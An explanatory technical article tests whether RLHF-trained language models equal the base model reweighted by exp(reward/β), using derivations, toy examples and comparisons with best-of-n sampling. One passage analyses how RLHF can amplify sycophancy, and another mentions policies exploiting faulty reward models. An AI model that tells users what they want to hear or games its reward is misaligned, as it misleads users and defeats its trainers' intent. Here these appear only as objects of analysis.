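# Testing whether RLHF policies equal reward-conditioned sampling from the base model

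## What does it mean to say that RLHF samples from the base model by reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training so that its answers score higher on some measure of human approval. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalizes departures from the starting model. This objective has an exact mathematical optimum, which is the starting model with each possible answer made more or less probable according to its score. Some researchers infer that a model trained with RLHF is best understood as the starting model "conditioned" on good answers. Whether actual trained models fit this description is an empirical question, and testing it requires a precise statement of the prediction.

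### Outputs, rewards and drift

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The product of these probabilities along a sequence is the probability of the whole sequence. For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution over complete outputs y, and it answers by drawing one sample from that distribution. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this distribution a policy, π. The model that training starts from is the reference model, π_0.

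"Base model" is a loose name for π_0, because this reference model has often already been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and sometimes further training. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for refining language models, reinforcement learning starts from a checkpoint that has already been through preference tuning (training on pairs of answers with one marked as better).

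The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four continuations of a text, asked for the best, and fitted a function r that tends to score the chosen one highest. The more common set-up now, which Korbak (2024) describes in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, trains the reward model on pairs of answers so that the difference between their scores predicts which one an annotator picks.

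Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced, replaces the reward model with a program and leaves the rest of the objective unchanged. In *Tulu 3*, the program gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem or for a satisfied formatting instruction, and 0 otherwise.

Closeness to the reference model needs a measure too, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

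KL(π‖π_0) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_0(y) )

The policy's drift, KL(π‖π_0), is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under π to its probability under π_0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. People often call it "KL distance", but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it doesn't meet the formal requirements for a distance. One reason is that the order of the distributions matters. Suppose a policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model gave that answer probability 1/10. The policy's drift is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The divergence in the opposite order is infinite, because π_0 puts probability on answers that the policy never gives.

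### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, RLHF sets out to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_0)

where E_π means the average over outputs drawn from π. The number β is a price, the amount of reward that a nat of drift must earn to be worth having. A small β lets the reward change the model more.

The usual reason for the penalty is that reward models make mistakes, which a policy trained on the score alone may exploit, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep outputs varied and, in their style tasks, where labellers judged only the style of a continuation, to keep the text coherent and on topic. As of 2026 most RLHF implementations include it, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training report on a science-reasoning model, describes dropping both the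 penalty and the reference model, because two H100 processors lacked the memory to hold the reference model alongside the policy. Without the penalty, β is zero and the derivation below does not supply a target.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier. Written as a sum over outputs, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_0(y) )

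and the probabilities must add up to one. Attach a multiplier λ to that constraint, differentiate with respect to the probability of one particular output, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π_0(y) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives log( π(y) / π_0(y) ) = (r(y) − λ − β)/β. Only r(y) on the right-hand side varies from output to output. So after exponentiating, everything else collects into one constant, and the constraint fixes its value:

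π*(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The objective is strictly concave, so its only maximiser is π*, the tilted distribution. The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs for the prompt. If π_0 gives an output zero probability, so does π*, whatever the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change π*, because the extra factor also appears in Z and cancels.

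A second piece of algebra matters more for testing. Take the logarithm of π* and rearrange it to get r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_0(y) + β log Z. Put this into the objective in place of r. The terms in log π_0 cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the identity in this exact form, and Korbak proves it. The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. Any shortfall from the best attainable value, divided by β, equals that divergence.

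A toy prompt with three possible answers makes this concrete.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | π* at β = 10 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 57% | 28% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 38% | 5% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 12% | 34% | 95% |

At β = 1, the tilted distribution π* reaches an objective value of 0.77, and the unchanged reference model reaches 0.50. A policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 2.30 for diverging from the reference model, so its objective value is −0.30, which is worse than no training. The reference model and the always-C policy fall short of π* by 0.27 and 1.07, which are their divergences from π*.

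The idea was developed in control theory before it was applied to language models. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) studied a class of control problems introduced by Todorov, in which steering a system is penalised by the KL divergence from its uncontrolled behaviour. The optimal behaviour is then the uncontrolled behaviour multiplied by the exponential of minus the state cost, and normalised. This is a Boltzmann distribution with reward as negative energy. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) develops this interpretation for language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied KL control to networks that generate melodies and molecules. The pretrained network replaced the uncontrolled dynamics, and the reward came from the rules of music theory or a score for drug-likeness.

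### Training as Bayesian inference

Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula for π* early on, in passing. Korbak, Perez and Buckley built an argument about what RLHF is around that formula in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022).

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or spreads it over several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They write that exploring poorly or exploiting a faulty reward can make collapse worse, but that it is a distinct problem. Even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences exactly, the optimal model still repeats its single best answer. They connect collapse with the loss of fluency and diversity that researchers had reported in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

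The argument is weaker for pass/fail rewards, where all correct outputs tie for the highest reward. Any distribution over correct outputs is optimal, whether varied or collapsed. Even a slight penalty breaks the tie.

With the penalty, Korbak and colleagues argue, training becomes an approximate application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior. The evidence is an invented yes/no event, "optimal", a device they take from control as inference, the framework that Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out. The event has probability exp(r(y)) for output y, which requires rewards of zero or below. Bayes' rule then gives

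p(y | optimal) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)) / p(optimal)

which is π* at β = 1, with Z as the overall probability of the event. Their example is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. In that case the conditioning is literal. Draw outputs from the reference model, keep each one with the probability that it is inoffensive, and the survivors follow π*.

For an ordinary reward model, this reading is more formal. Subtracting the highest possible reward makes all rewards non-positive, so dividing them by β and exponentiating gives valid probabilities, but nobody has observed an event with those probabilities. If the reward model was trained on pairs, though, the difference between two scores does have a meaning. It is the log-odds that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by those odds. At β = 0.1,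 it multiplies the ratio by the tenth power of the odds, as if ten independent annotators had all made the same choice.

Variational inference approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the member with the smallest KL divergence from it. By the identity above, maximising the RLHF objective is such a search. Korbak and colleagues also compare methods to argue that RLHF works because it minimises this divergence. Reward maximisation without the divergence term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which is not reinforcement learning and minimises the KL divergence with the arguments reversed, gets results comparable to RLHF. This comparison is decent support for thinking in terms of target distributions, but it provides little evidence about how close a particular training run comes to its target.

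### Choosing the target and reaching it

Their framework separates modelling from inference. Modelling means choosing a target distribution that expresses the desired behaviour. Inference means trying to produce samples from that distribution, either by training a new model or by filtering the old one's outputs. Either step can fail, since the target may not capture what people want and the trained model may not match the target.

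We can test a trained policy against the optimum, π*, because the reference model π_0, the reward r and β determine π* before any training takes place. Nobody can sum over all possible outputs to compute the normalizing constant Z, but one can approximate π* by drawing many samples from π_0 and weighting each by exp(r/β). Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019 to compare their trained policies with the optimum.

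There are good reasons to expect some gap between a trained policy and the tilted distribution. A network of a given design may be unable to represent that distribution. Training also relies on approximate optimisers, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. One example is PPO, an algorithm that samples outputs and raises the probability of those that did better than expected. Fan likewise limits the equivalence to the target, not the policy that a practical algorithm produces. Korbak's thesis explicitly separates two claims. The algebra establishes the first, that RLHF is conditioning "in the limit", because the distribution that maximises its objective is a posterior. It does not settle the stronger "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", that policies trained in practice are best seen as conditional models.

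In 2022, Korbak and colleagues conceded that their account did not explain why average reward rises roughly with the square root of the policy's drift from the base model during RLHF training.

### Three readings of "conditioning on reward"

People who say that RLHF conditions a model on reward can have different things in mind, and the predictions differ.

One is the soft tilt, π*, derived above. Every output the reference model could produce remains possible, and its probability changes smoothly with its reward.

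Another is the hard filter, which removes every unacceptable output and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse, where the filter removes every output that contains a curse. For a pass/fail reward, the hard filter is the limit of the soft tilt as β goes to zero. Real settings can be very close to that limit. The final 8-billion-parameter RLVR model in *Tulu 3* used β = 0.05 with a reward of 10, so in theory the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by exp(200), or about 10 to the 87th power. For graded rewards the limit is stricter, since only the top-scoring outputs survive.

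The remaining reading involves no reward maximisation. Instead, one trains a model to predict text together with its ratings, then prompts it with a high rating. Korbak tested this as a pretraining method, using a special marker for good text, and it was generally the best of the five methods he compared. A perfect learner would reproduce the training text's distribution conditioned on the label. The prior is the distribution of the labelled text, not π_0. There is no β, and how selective the model is depends on what the labels mean and which one the prompt contains. If the text consisted of samples from the reference model and the labels were pass/fail, a perfect learner prompted with "pass" would match the filtered model.

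The soft tilt maximises the RLHF objective, and the hard filter is its limiting case for pass/fail rewards. A model trained on rated text could match its ratings perfectly, but we would learn nothing from that about whether RLHF reaches π*.

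## What must a trained model look like if the claim is true?

If training reaches the tilted distribution, the trained model's probabilities must follow several simple rules, which anyone with samples and log-probabilities from both models can check. The rules all come from the formula π*(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. A prompt with only four possible outputs, with β = 1, is enough to illustrate them.

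| Output | Reward | Reference model | Tilted distribution | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.239 | −0.738 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.390 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.262 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.177 | 1.262 |

The normalising constant Z is 0.50 + 0.45e + 0.05e², or about 2.093. The last column gives the log-ratio, log π*(y) − log π_0(y), which is how much training changes an output's log-probability.

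### The log-ratio is linear in the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log π*(y) − log π_0(y) = r(y)/β − log Z

So a plot of log-ratios against rewards for a single prompt should be a straight line with slope 1/β. The intercept, −log Z, depends on the prompt but not on the output. In the example, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −log 2.093, or −0.738. Only the tilted distribution has this property, because for a given slope, only one intercept makes the probabilities add up to one.

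Subtracting one output's log-ratio from another's removes Z. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the result as a rule that the log-odds of one answer over another rise by the difference in their rewards divided by β. They point out that the exact optimum can still favour the worse answer if the reference model favours it strongly enough. In the example, output 4 has the highest reward but starts at odds of 1 to 10 against output 1. The tilt multiplies those odds by e², about 7.4, so output 1 stays ahead. A trained model that prefers an answer with a lower reward is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the claim. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the same formula to explain why training can seem to change behaviour suddenly. As β falls, a rare but well-rewarded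 output overtakes a common one at some threshold, which is about 0.87 for outputs 4 and 1.

The rule applies to complete outputs, so the probability of a single token has to reflect everything that could follow it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the token-level version, in which the optimal policy weights each token by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations from that token. Suppose outputs 1 and 2 begin with "The" and outputs 3 and 4 begin with "So". The probability of "So" as the first word then rises from 0.20 to 0.37, though no reward attaches to the word itself.

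Even with a perfect optimiser, the rule also fails when chance events outside the model affect the outcome. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive tool outputs and user messages as they work. Such an agent controls its own tokens but not the replies it gets, so its log-ratio no longer recovers the reward. It recovers the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average action at that point. The cleanest tests therefore use tasks where the model writes the whole output.

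The linear form also depends on which divergence the penalty uses. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the optimum for a family of penalties in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. If the penalty is the reversed KL divergence, KL(π_0‖π), their formula makes π_0(y)/π*(y) linear in the reward, so the log-ratio is a nonlinear function of the reward.

### Equally rewarded outputs keep their proportions

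The tilt multiplies the probabilities of two outputs with equal rewards by the same factor, so the ratio between them can't change. Outputs 2 and 3 both have a reward of 1. Their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.15 in the reference model and 0.390 and 0.195 in the tilted distribution, a ratio of 2 to 1 in both cases.

Checking this requires knowing that two outputs score the same, but not the values of β or Z. The rule also holds for the other penalties for which Wu and colleagues obtain an explicit optimum, because the multiplying factor still depends on the output only through its reward. A trained model that keeps the proportions between equally scored outputs but departs from the linear relation with reward could therefore be the optimum for another penalty. If the model changes those proportions, it is not the optimum for any of these penalties under the reward in question.

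With a pass/fail reward, the rule applies separately within the correct outputs and within the incorrect ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the filtered model, which is the limit as β approaches zero, has the least drift of all distributions that give only correct outputs.

### No output gains more than a fixed factor

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can make an output at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. This is because exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β), and Z is at least 1, since it is an average of numbers no smaller than 1. At β = 0.5 the cap is about 7.4, so an output that the reference model gives once in a million samples can appear at most about once in 135,000 samples from the trained model. For rewards with a different range, the cap is exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the highest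 and lowest possible rewards. In the four-output example, the gap is 2 and β = 1, so the cap is also about 7.4, and output 4 stays within it by becoming 3.5 times as likely.

How much this excludes depends on β. With the *Tulu 3* settings, the cap is exp(200), which rules out nothing that anyone could observe.

The reward here is the total for the whole output. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a small counterexample for rewards that accumulate. At each step, an agent chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. The reference policy picks each with equal probability, and the episode ends at a random time. At β = 1, a run of ten rewarded choices is about 45 times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference policy, and this ratio grows without limit as runs get longer. For a single reward between 0 and 1, the ratio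 is at most 2.7.

### With a pass/fail reward, every prompt's log-odds rise equally

If correct outputs have a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the tilt multiplies the total probability of the correct outputs by exp(1/β) and leaves the rest unchanged before normalising. If the reference model's success rate on a prompt is p, the odds of success therefore go from p/(1 − p) to exp(1/β) · p/(1 − p), and the log-odds rise by 1/β regardless of p.

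In percentages, the same shift looks uneven across prompts. At β = 0.5, a prompt with 1% success goes to 7%, one with 50% goes to 88%, and one with 90% goes to 98.5%. Dymetman inverts the formula and treats β as a proxy for a target success rate. Lifting a prompt from 1% to 90% takes a β of about 0.15, while lifting one from 50% to 90% takes about 0.46. If one β applies to all prompts, the designer cannot choose the final success rate of each.

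The log-odds rule is the easiest prediction to check on real models, since it needs only success rates. But a policy that has collapsed onto a single correct answer can also show exactly the predicted shift, so the rule identifies the tilt only when combined with the rule about proportions.

The objective itself may also produce an uneven shift. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers a reward for getting at least one of k samples right, again with a KL penalty. At that optimum, the log-odds of success rise by k(1 − p)^(k−1)/β, where p is now the success rate after training. With k = 8, the rise is 3.8/β for a prompt that ends at a 10% success rate and 0.06/β for one that ends at 50%. Correct outputs still keep their proportions relative to one another.

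*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same calculation to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The tilt makes a trait more common if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the reference model's outputs with the trait than among those without it. A higher average reward does not guarantee this. Suppose every sycophantic answer earns 1, while 99% of the other answers earn 0 and the remaining 1% earn 5. The average reward is 1 for sycophantic answers and 0.05 for the others. At β = 2, the tilt multiplies the odds of sycophancy by about 1.5. At β = 0.5, the odds fall by a factor of about 30, because the rare answers that earn 5 dominate the average of exp(r/β).

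### Drift follows from the mean reward

Averaging the straight-line formula over outputs drawn from π* gives the drift:

KL(π*‖π_0) = E[r]/β − log Z

In the example, the mean reward is 0.938 and log Z is 0.738. Their difference, computed from the unrounded values, is 0.199 nats. Weighting the log-ratios in the table by the tilted probabilities and summing them also gives 0.199 nats.

For any other policy, the drift is larger than this formula predicts by exactly KL(π‖π*), the policy's divergence from the tilt. For example, a policy that gives output 1 with probability 0.531 and output 4 with probability 0.469 also has a mean reward of 0.938, but its drift is 1.08 nats. The extra 0.88 nats is its divergence from π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this as a kind of Pythagorean theorem. The tilt therefore has the smallest drift of all distributions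 with the same mean reward. One equation would be enough to test the whole claim on a prompt if log Z were easy to estimate. At small β, log Z is hard to estimate because a few rare, highly rewarded outputs can dominate the average that defines Z.

### Why the claim can become empty

Take any policy π that can produce the same outputs as the reference model, and invent a reward for it:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_0(y) )

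If r = β log(π/π_0), then exp(r/β) equals π/π_0, Z equals 1, and the tilted distribution is π itself. Every model for which this reward is defined is therefore an exact tilt of the reference model, no matter how it was trained or how badly the training went.

Suppose training on the four-output prompt produced the probabilities 0.10, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.05. This model fails under the actual rewards, because output 2 is 16 times as likely as output 3 when it should be twice as likely. But the same model is a perfect tilt at β = 1 under invented rewards of −1.61, 0.98, −1.10 and 0, which are chosen to reproduce its probabilities.

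Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this identity in *Direct Preference Optimization* to derive the training method known as DPO. They take the usual model of human choices between two answers, which depends only on the difference in reward, and replace the reward with β log(π/π_0), since Z cancels in the difference. This gives a classification loss on the policy's own probabilities, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The preference data limit which log-ratios fit, as a fixed reward would.

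*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) states that any language model can be viewed as the solution to a KL-constrained reinforcement learning problem. The paper applies this equivalence to Vicuna, which learned by imitating shared ChatGPT conversations and never had a reward. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) likewise uses it to justify treating models from supervised fine-tuning as optimal for an implicit reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on the same equivalence, but notes that although the policy is optimal for its own implied reward at every moment of training, this does not imply that it maximises any fixed reward.

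A test must therefore fix both the reward and the reference model in advance. The reward should be the one used in the training run, including any bonuses for format or length. The reference matters as much as the reward because, for any policy and any reward, a reference proportional to π(y) exp(−r(y)/β) makes the policy an exact tilt. If either can be chosen freely, the claim can't fail. Leaving β free weakens the test less, since β is a single number. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, which compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n for image generators, Bhatnagar (2026) made this kind of commitment by fixing the base model's settings, the number of samples and the primary test in a written plan before generating any test image.

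### The stated β, or some β

The claim can be read in two ways. The strong claim is that the trained model is the tilt at the β in the training configuration. The weak claim is that the model is a tilt at some β, the same for all prompts. On a plot of log-ratios against rewards, the weak claim predicts parallel straight lines, and the strong claim also predicts their slope. If the four-output run had ended at 0.363, 0.359, 0.179 and 0.099, the trained model would be the exact tilt for β = 2. With a stated β of 1, that result would refute the strong claim but not the weak one.

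The two can differ for ordinary reasons. A run may stop before it reaches its optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses RLHF as a way of conditioning a model, notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once drift reaches a threshold. The strong claim needs a stated β, so only the weak claim can apply to a run without a penalty. The scale of the reward also matters, because the tilt depends only on the ratio of reward to β. A program that rescales rewards during training therefore changes β in effect.

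GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, rescales the rewards. For each prompt, it samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that the optimum then depends on the mean and variance of the previous policy's rewards as well as on the reference model. For a pass/fail reward with success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it turns a gap of 1 between right and wrong answers into a gap of 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. The target of a single update is still a tilt on each prompt, but the tilt is stronger where success is rare. A perfectly executed GRPO update could therefore fail to satisfy even the weak claim.

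A weaker version of the claim allows a separate β for each prompt. With graded rewards, the log of the ratio between the trained and base models' probabilities must still be a straight-line function of reward within each prompt. With pass/fail rewards, some β fits any increase in a prompt's success rate, so the only test left is whether responses with the same reward keep the relative proportions they had in the base model.

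### Which model is the reference?

Korbak and colleagues call the prior "pretrained", and so does *Conditioning Predictive Models*, though the reference model is often a supervised checkpoint. The difference affects every prediction above. Write b for the raw pretrained model and π_0 for the supervised checkpoint. If training reaches its target exactly, a comparison with the pretrained model gives

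log π*(y) − log b(y) = r(y)/β − log Z + [ log π_0(y) − log b(y) ]

The bracket is the change supervised fine-tuning made to that output's probability, and it need not be related to the reward. Suppose the pretrained model gave the four outputs probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10, and supervised fine-tuning moved them to the reference values in the table. Outputs 2 and 3 have equal rewards, yet their ratio goes from 1 to 4 in the pretrained model to 2 to 1 in the final model. Supervised fine-tuning caused all of this eightfold change, but someone comparing only those two models would attribute it to reinforcement learning. In the same comparison, the log-odds of success would rise by different amounts on different prompts, and outputs could exceed the cap.

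Li and Liu write supervised fine-tuning as a tilt of the pretrained model too, with a reward equal to β times the log-ratio between the demonstrations and the pretrained model. The final model is then a tilt of the pretrained model by the sum of this reward and the RLHF reward. The algebra is correct, but the supervised half is the empty identity again, because its reward comes from the distribution it is supposed to explain. Li and Liu caution that practical fine-tuning doesn't construct such a reward.

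Repeated training with the same reward is an easier case. If each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, exact tilts combine into one tilt, so ten rounds at β = 1 give the same distribution as tilting the original model once at β = 0.1. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the pass/fail version, in which the log-odds changes from successive updates add. The weak claim can then hold relative to the original model even though no round used the fitted β.

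Outsiders often can't get the right pair of models. Oh and colleagues explain that the proper reference may be a pretrained model, a supervised checkpoint or the previous round's policy, depending on how the developer trained the model, and that most developers don't release intermediate checkpoints. They also warn that when the reference is too distant, generic differences between the models dominate the log-ratio. When Rafailov and colleagues had no supervised checkpoint for a dialogue task, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. This works for a new training run, where the experimenter chooses the reference, but it can't recover the missing reference for somebody else's finished model.

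### When the tilt is literally a posterior

None of these predictions depends on calling the tilt a Bayesian posterior. In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) explains that this description is exact only if there is a single joint probability distribution over outputs and some signal in which the distribution of outputs given the signal equals the optimal policy. The log-ratio must then equal the pointwise mutual information between output and signal, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would if they were independent. Ortega stresses that KL-regularised objectives do not in general meet this condition.

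For one prompt with bounded rewards, it is easy to invent a signal that meets the condition, as Korbak and colleagues do with their "optimal" event. The condition is harder to meet when the signal is something real, such as a reader's approval. Suppose readers approve of the four outputs 13.5%, 36.8%, 36.8% and 100% of the time. These rates equal exp(r − 2), and the reference model's overall approval rate is 28.3%. The pointwise mutual information between output 4 and approval is log(1/0.283), or 1.262, which matches the output's log-ratio in the table. With these rates, keeping only the approved outputs gives exactly the tilted distribution at β = 1.

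If β is halved to 0.5 and the readers stay the same, the trained model no longer matches the base model conditioned on one reader's approval, because the tilt now corresponds to approval of each output by two independent readers. A literal posterior for a given signal therefore fixes β, whereas a developer can set β to any value. A trained model could satisfy all the predictions at its stated β without being conditioned on any event that actually occurs.

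## Can best-of-n and rejection sampling stand in for the predicted distribution?

Researchers can compare a trained policy with the tilted distribution by drawing outputs from the reference model and selecting among them by reward. Some selection rules reproduce the tilted distribution exactly, or as closely as the number of draws allows. Best-of-n, the most popular rule, generally samples from a different distribution, but researchers often judge trained policies against it.

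### Rejection sampling is exact

Rejection sampling draws an output y from the reference model π_0 and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects y, it draws again. The chance of drawing and accepting y is proportional to π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β), so the accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the four-output example at β = 1, the acceptance probabilities equal the readers' approval rates given earlier, so the procedure accepts about 28% of draws.

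Rejection sampling takes exp(r_max/β)/Z draws on average to accept one sample. *Q-Probe* (2024), a paper on steering a language model by reweighting its samples with a small learned scoring function, gives this average as M, an upper bound on exp(r/β), which is right only if Z = 1. In the example, the smallest valid M is e², or 7.4, about twice the true expected number of draws.

Pass/fail rewards suit this method well because the maximum reward is known and, at a small β, the sampler keeps drawing until it gets a correct answer. This produces samples from the filtered model, each taking an average of 1/p draws for a prompt with success rate p. Even a prompt with a 1% success rate takes only about 100 draws per sample.

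Rejection sampling is harder with a learned reward model, because the reward often has no known maximum. If r_max is set too low, the sampler accepts every output whose reward exceeds it with probability 1 and underweights the best ones. If r_max is set high enough to be safe, the sampler may reject nearly everything. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies low acceptance as the main difficulty, since the ratio between the target and reference probabilities often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

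Suppose the rewards for the reference model's outputs to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The tilt moves this distribution up by 1/β and leaves its spread unchanged. At β = 0.2, the tilted distribution's average reward is five standard deviations above the reference model's average. The reference model produces an output that good about once in 3.5 million draws.

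A simpler rule accepts the first output whose reward reaches a threshold. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses this rule as "rewind-and-repeat". If a reference output reaches the threshold with probability w, the drift is log(1/w). If the rule takes M draws, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the drift, with the sum taken as zero when M = 1. The rule gives the filtered model when the reward is pass/fail. It differs from the soft tilt when rewards are graded, because it gives no extra weight to outputs that score well above the threshold.

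The terminology is a trap here. Many papers, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* warns, write "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-n.

### Importance resampling and soft best-of-n

Importance resampling draws a fixed number n of outputs from the reference model, weights each by exp(r/β), and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this procedure under the name "soft best-of-n", and *Q-Probe* uses it with a learned score as the reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) also motivates it by the Gumbel-max trick. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each output's r/β and keeping the output with the highest total gives the same selection probabilities.

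The procedure in effect replaces the normalising constant Z with the average weight in a batch of n draws. A highly rewarded output raises the average of its own batch, so the procedure picks it less often than sampling from the tilted distribution would. With two draws at β = 1, output 4 of the example has a probability of 7.9%, compared with 17.7% under the tilted distribution. Outputs 2 and 3 keep their 2-to-1 ratio.

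*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If π_soft is the distribution that soft best-of-n samples from, then KL(π*‖π_soft) is at most log(1 + c²/n), where c is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) under the reference model, divided by its mean. In the four-output example, c² is about 0.50, so the bound is 0.22 nats for two draws and 0.005 nats for a hundred. The actual divergence for two draws is 0.074 nats.

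The number of draws needed rises steeply as β falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound becomes sinh²(1/(2β))/n. At β = 1, ten draws give a bound of 0.027 nats. At β = 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 200,000 draws. *Q-Probe* used 48 draws at β = 0.1 in its main experiments. If its scores spanned a range of 1, the theorem would guarantee only a divergence below about 4.8 nats, which is too loose for a precise test. These are worst-case figures, and a prompt on which the reference model often produces good outputs needs far fewer draws.

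The number of draws limits how far selection can move the distribution. An output must appear among the n draws to be selected, so no selection rule can make it more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. The drift is therefore at most log n. In the normal example, the tilt at β = 0.2 has a drift of 12.5 nats, so matching it takes at least about 270,000 draws per sample. Sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights and resamples partly written outputs, can make the search more efficient.

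### Best-of-n is a tilt by a different reward

Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is the limit of soft best-of-n as β goes to zero with n fixed.

Suppose rewards are continuous, so that ties never occur, and let F(r) be the probability that an output of the reference model scores at most r. Best-of-n returns y if y is one of the n draws and the other n − 1 all score lower. There are n positions that y could occupy, and the others all score lower with probability F(r(y))^(n−1). Hence

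π_n(y) = n F(r(y))^(n−1) π_0(y)

Taking logarithms gives

log π_n(y) − log π_0(y) = (n − 1) log F(r(y)) + log n

This is the formula for a tilted distribution, with log F(r) as the reward, 1/(n − 1) as β, and log n in place of −log Z. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n with a single draw, makes the same connection. Best-of-n is therefore an exact optimum of the RLHF objective, but with log F(r) as the reward instead of r.

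The substitute reward depends only on how an output ranks among the reference model's outputs. Doubling every reward therefore doesn't change best-of-n, but it has the same effect on the ordinary tilt as halving β. With n = 16, best-of-n makes an output at the 99th percentile about 13.8 times as likely as under the reference model and one at the 99.9th percentile about 15.8 times as likely, however far apart their rewards are. It makes an output at the median about 2,000 times less likely. As Sessa and colleagues observe, the logarithm puts much more weight on avoiding bad outputs than on finding exceptional ones.

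The two tilts coincide only if log F(r) is a straight-line function of r. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for distinct rewards and n of at least 2, this requires rewards to have a maximum and each output's shortfall from it to follow an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1). There is no general reason for a reward model's scores to have this shape.

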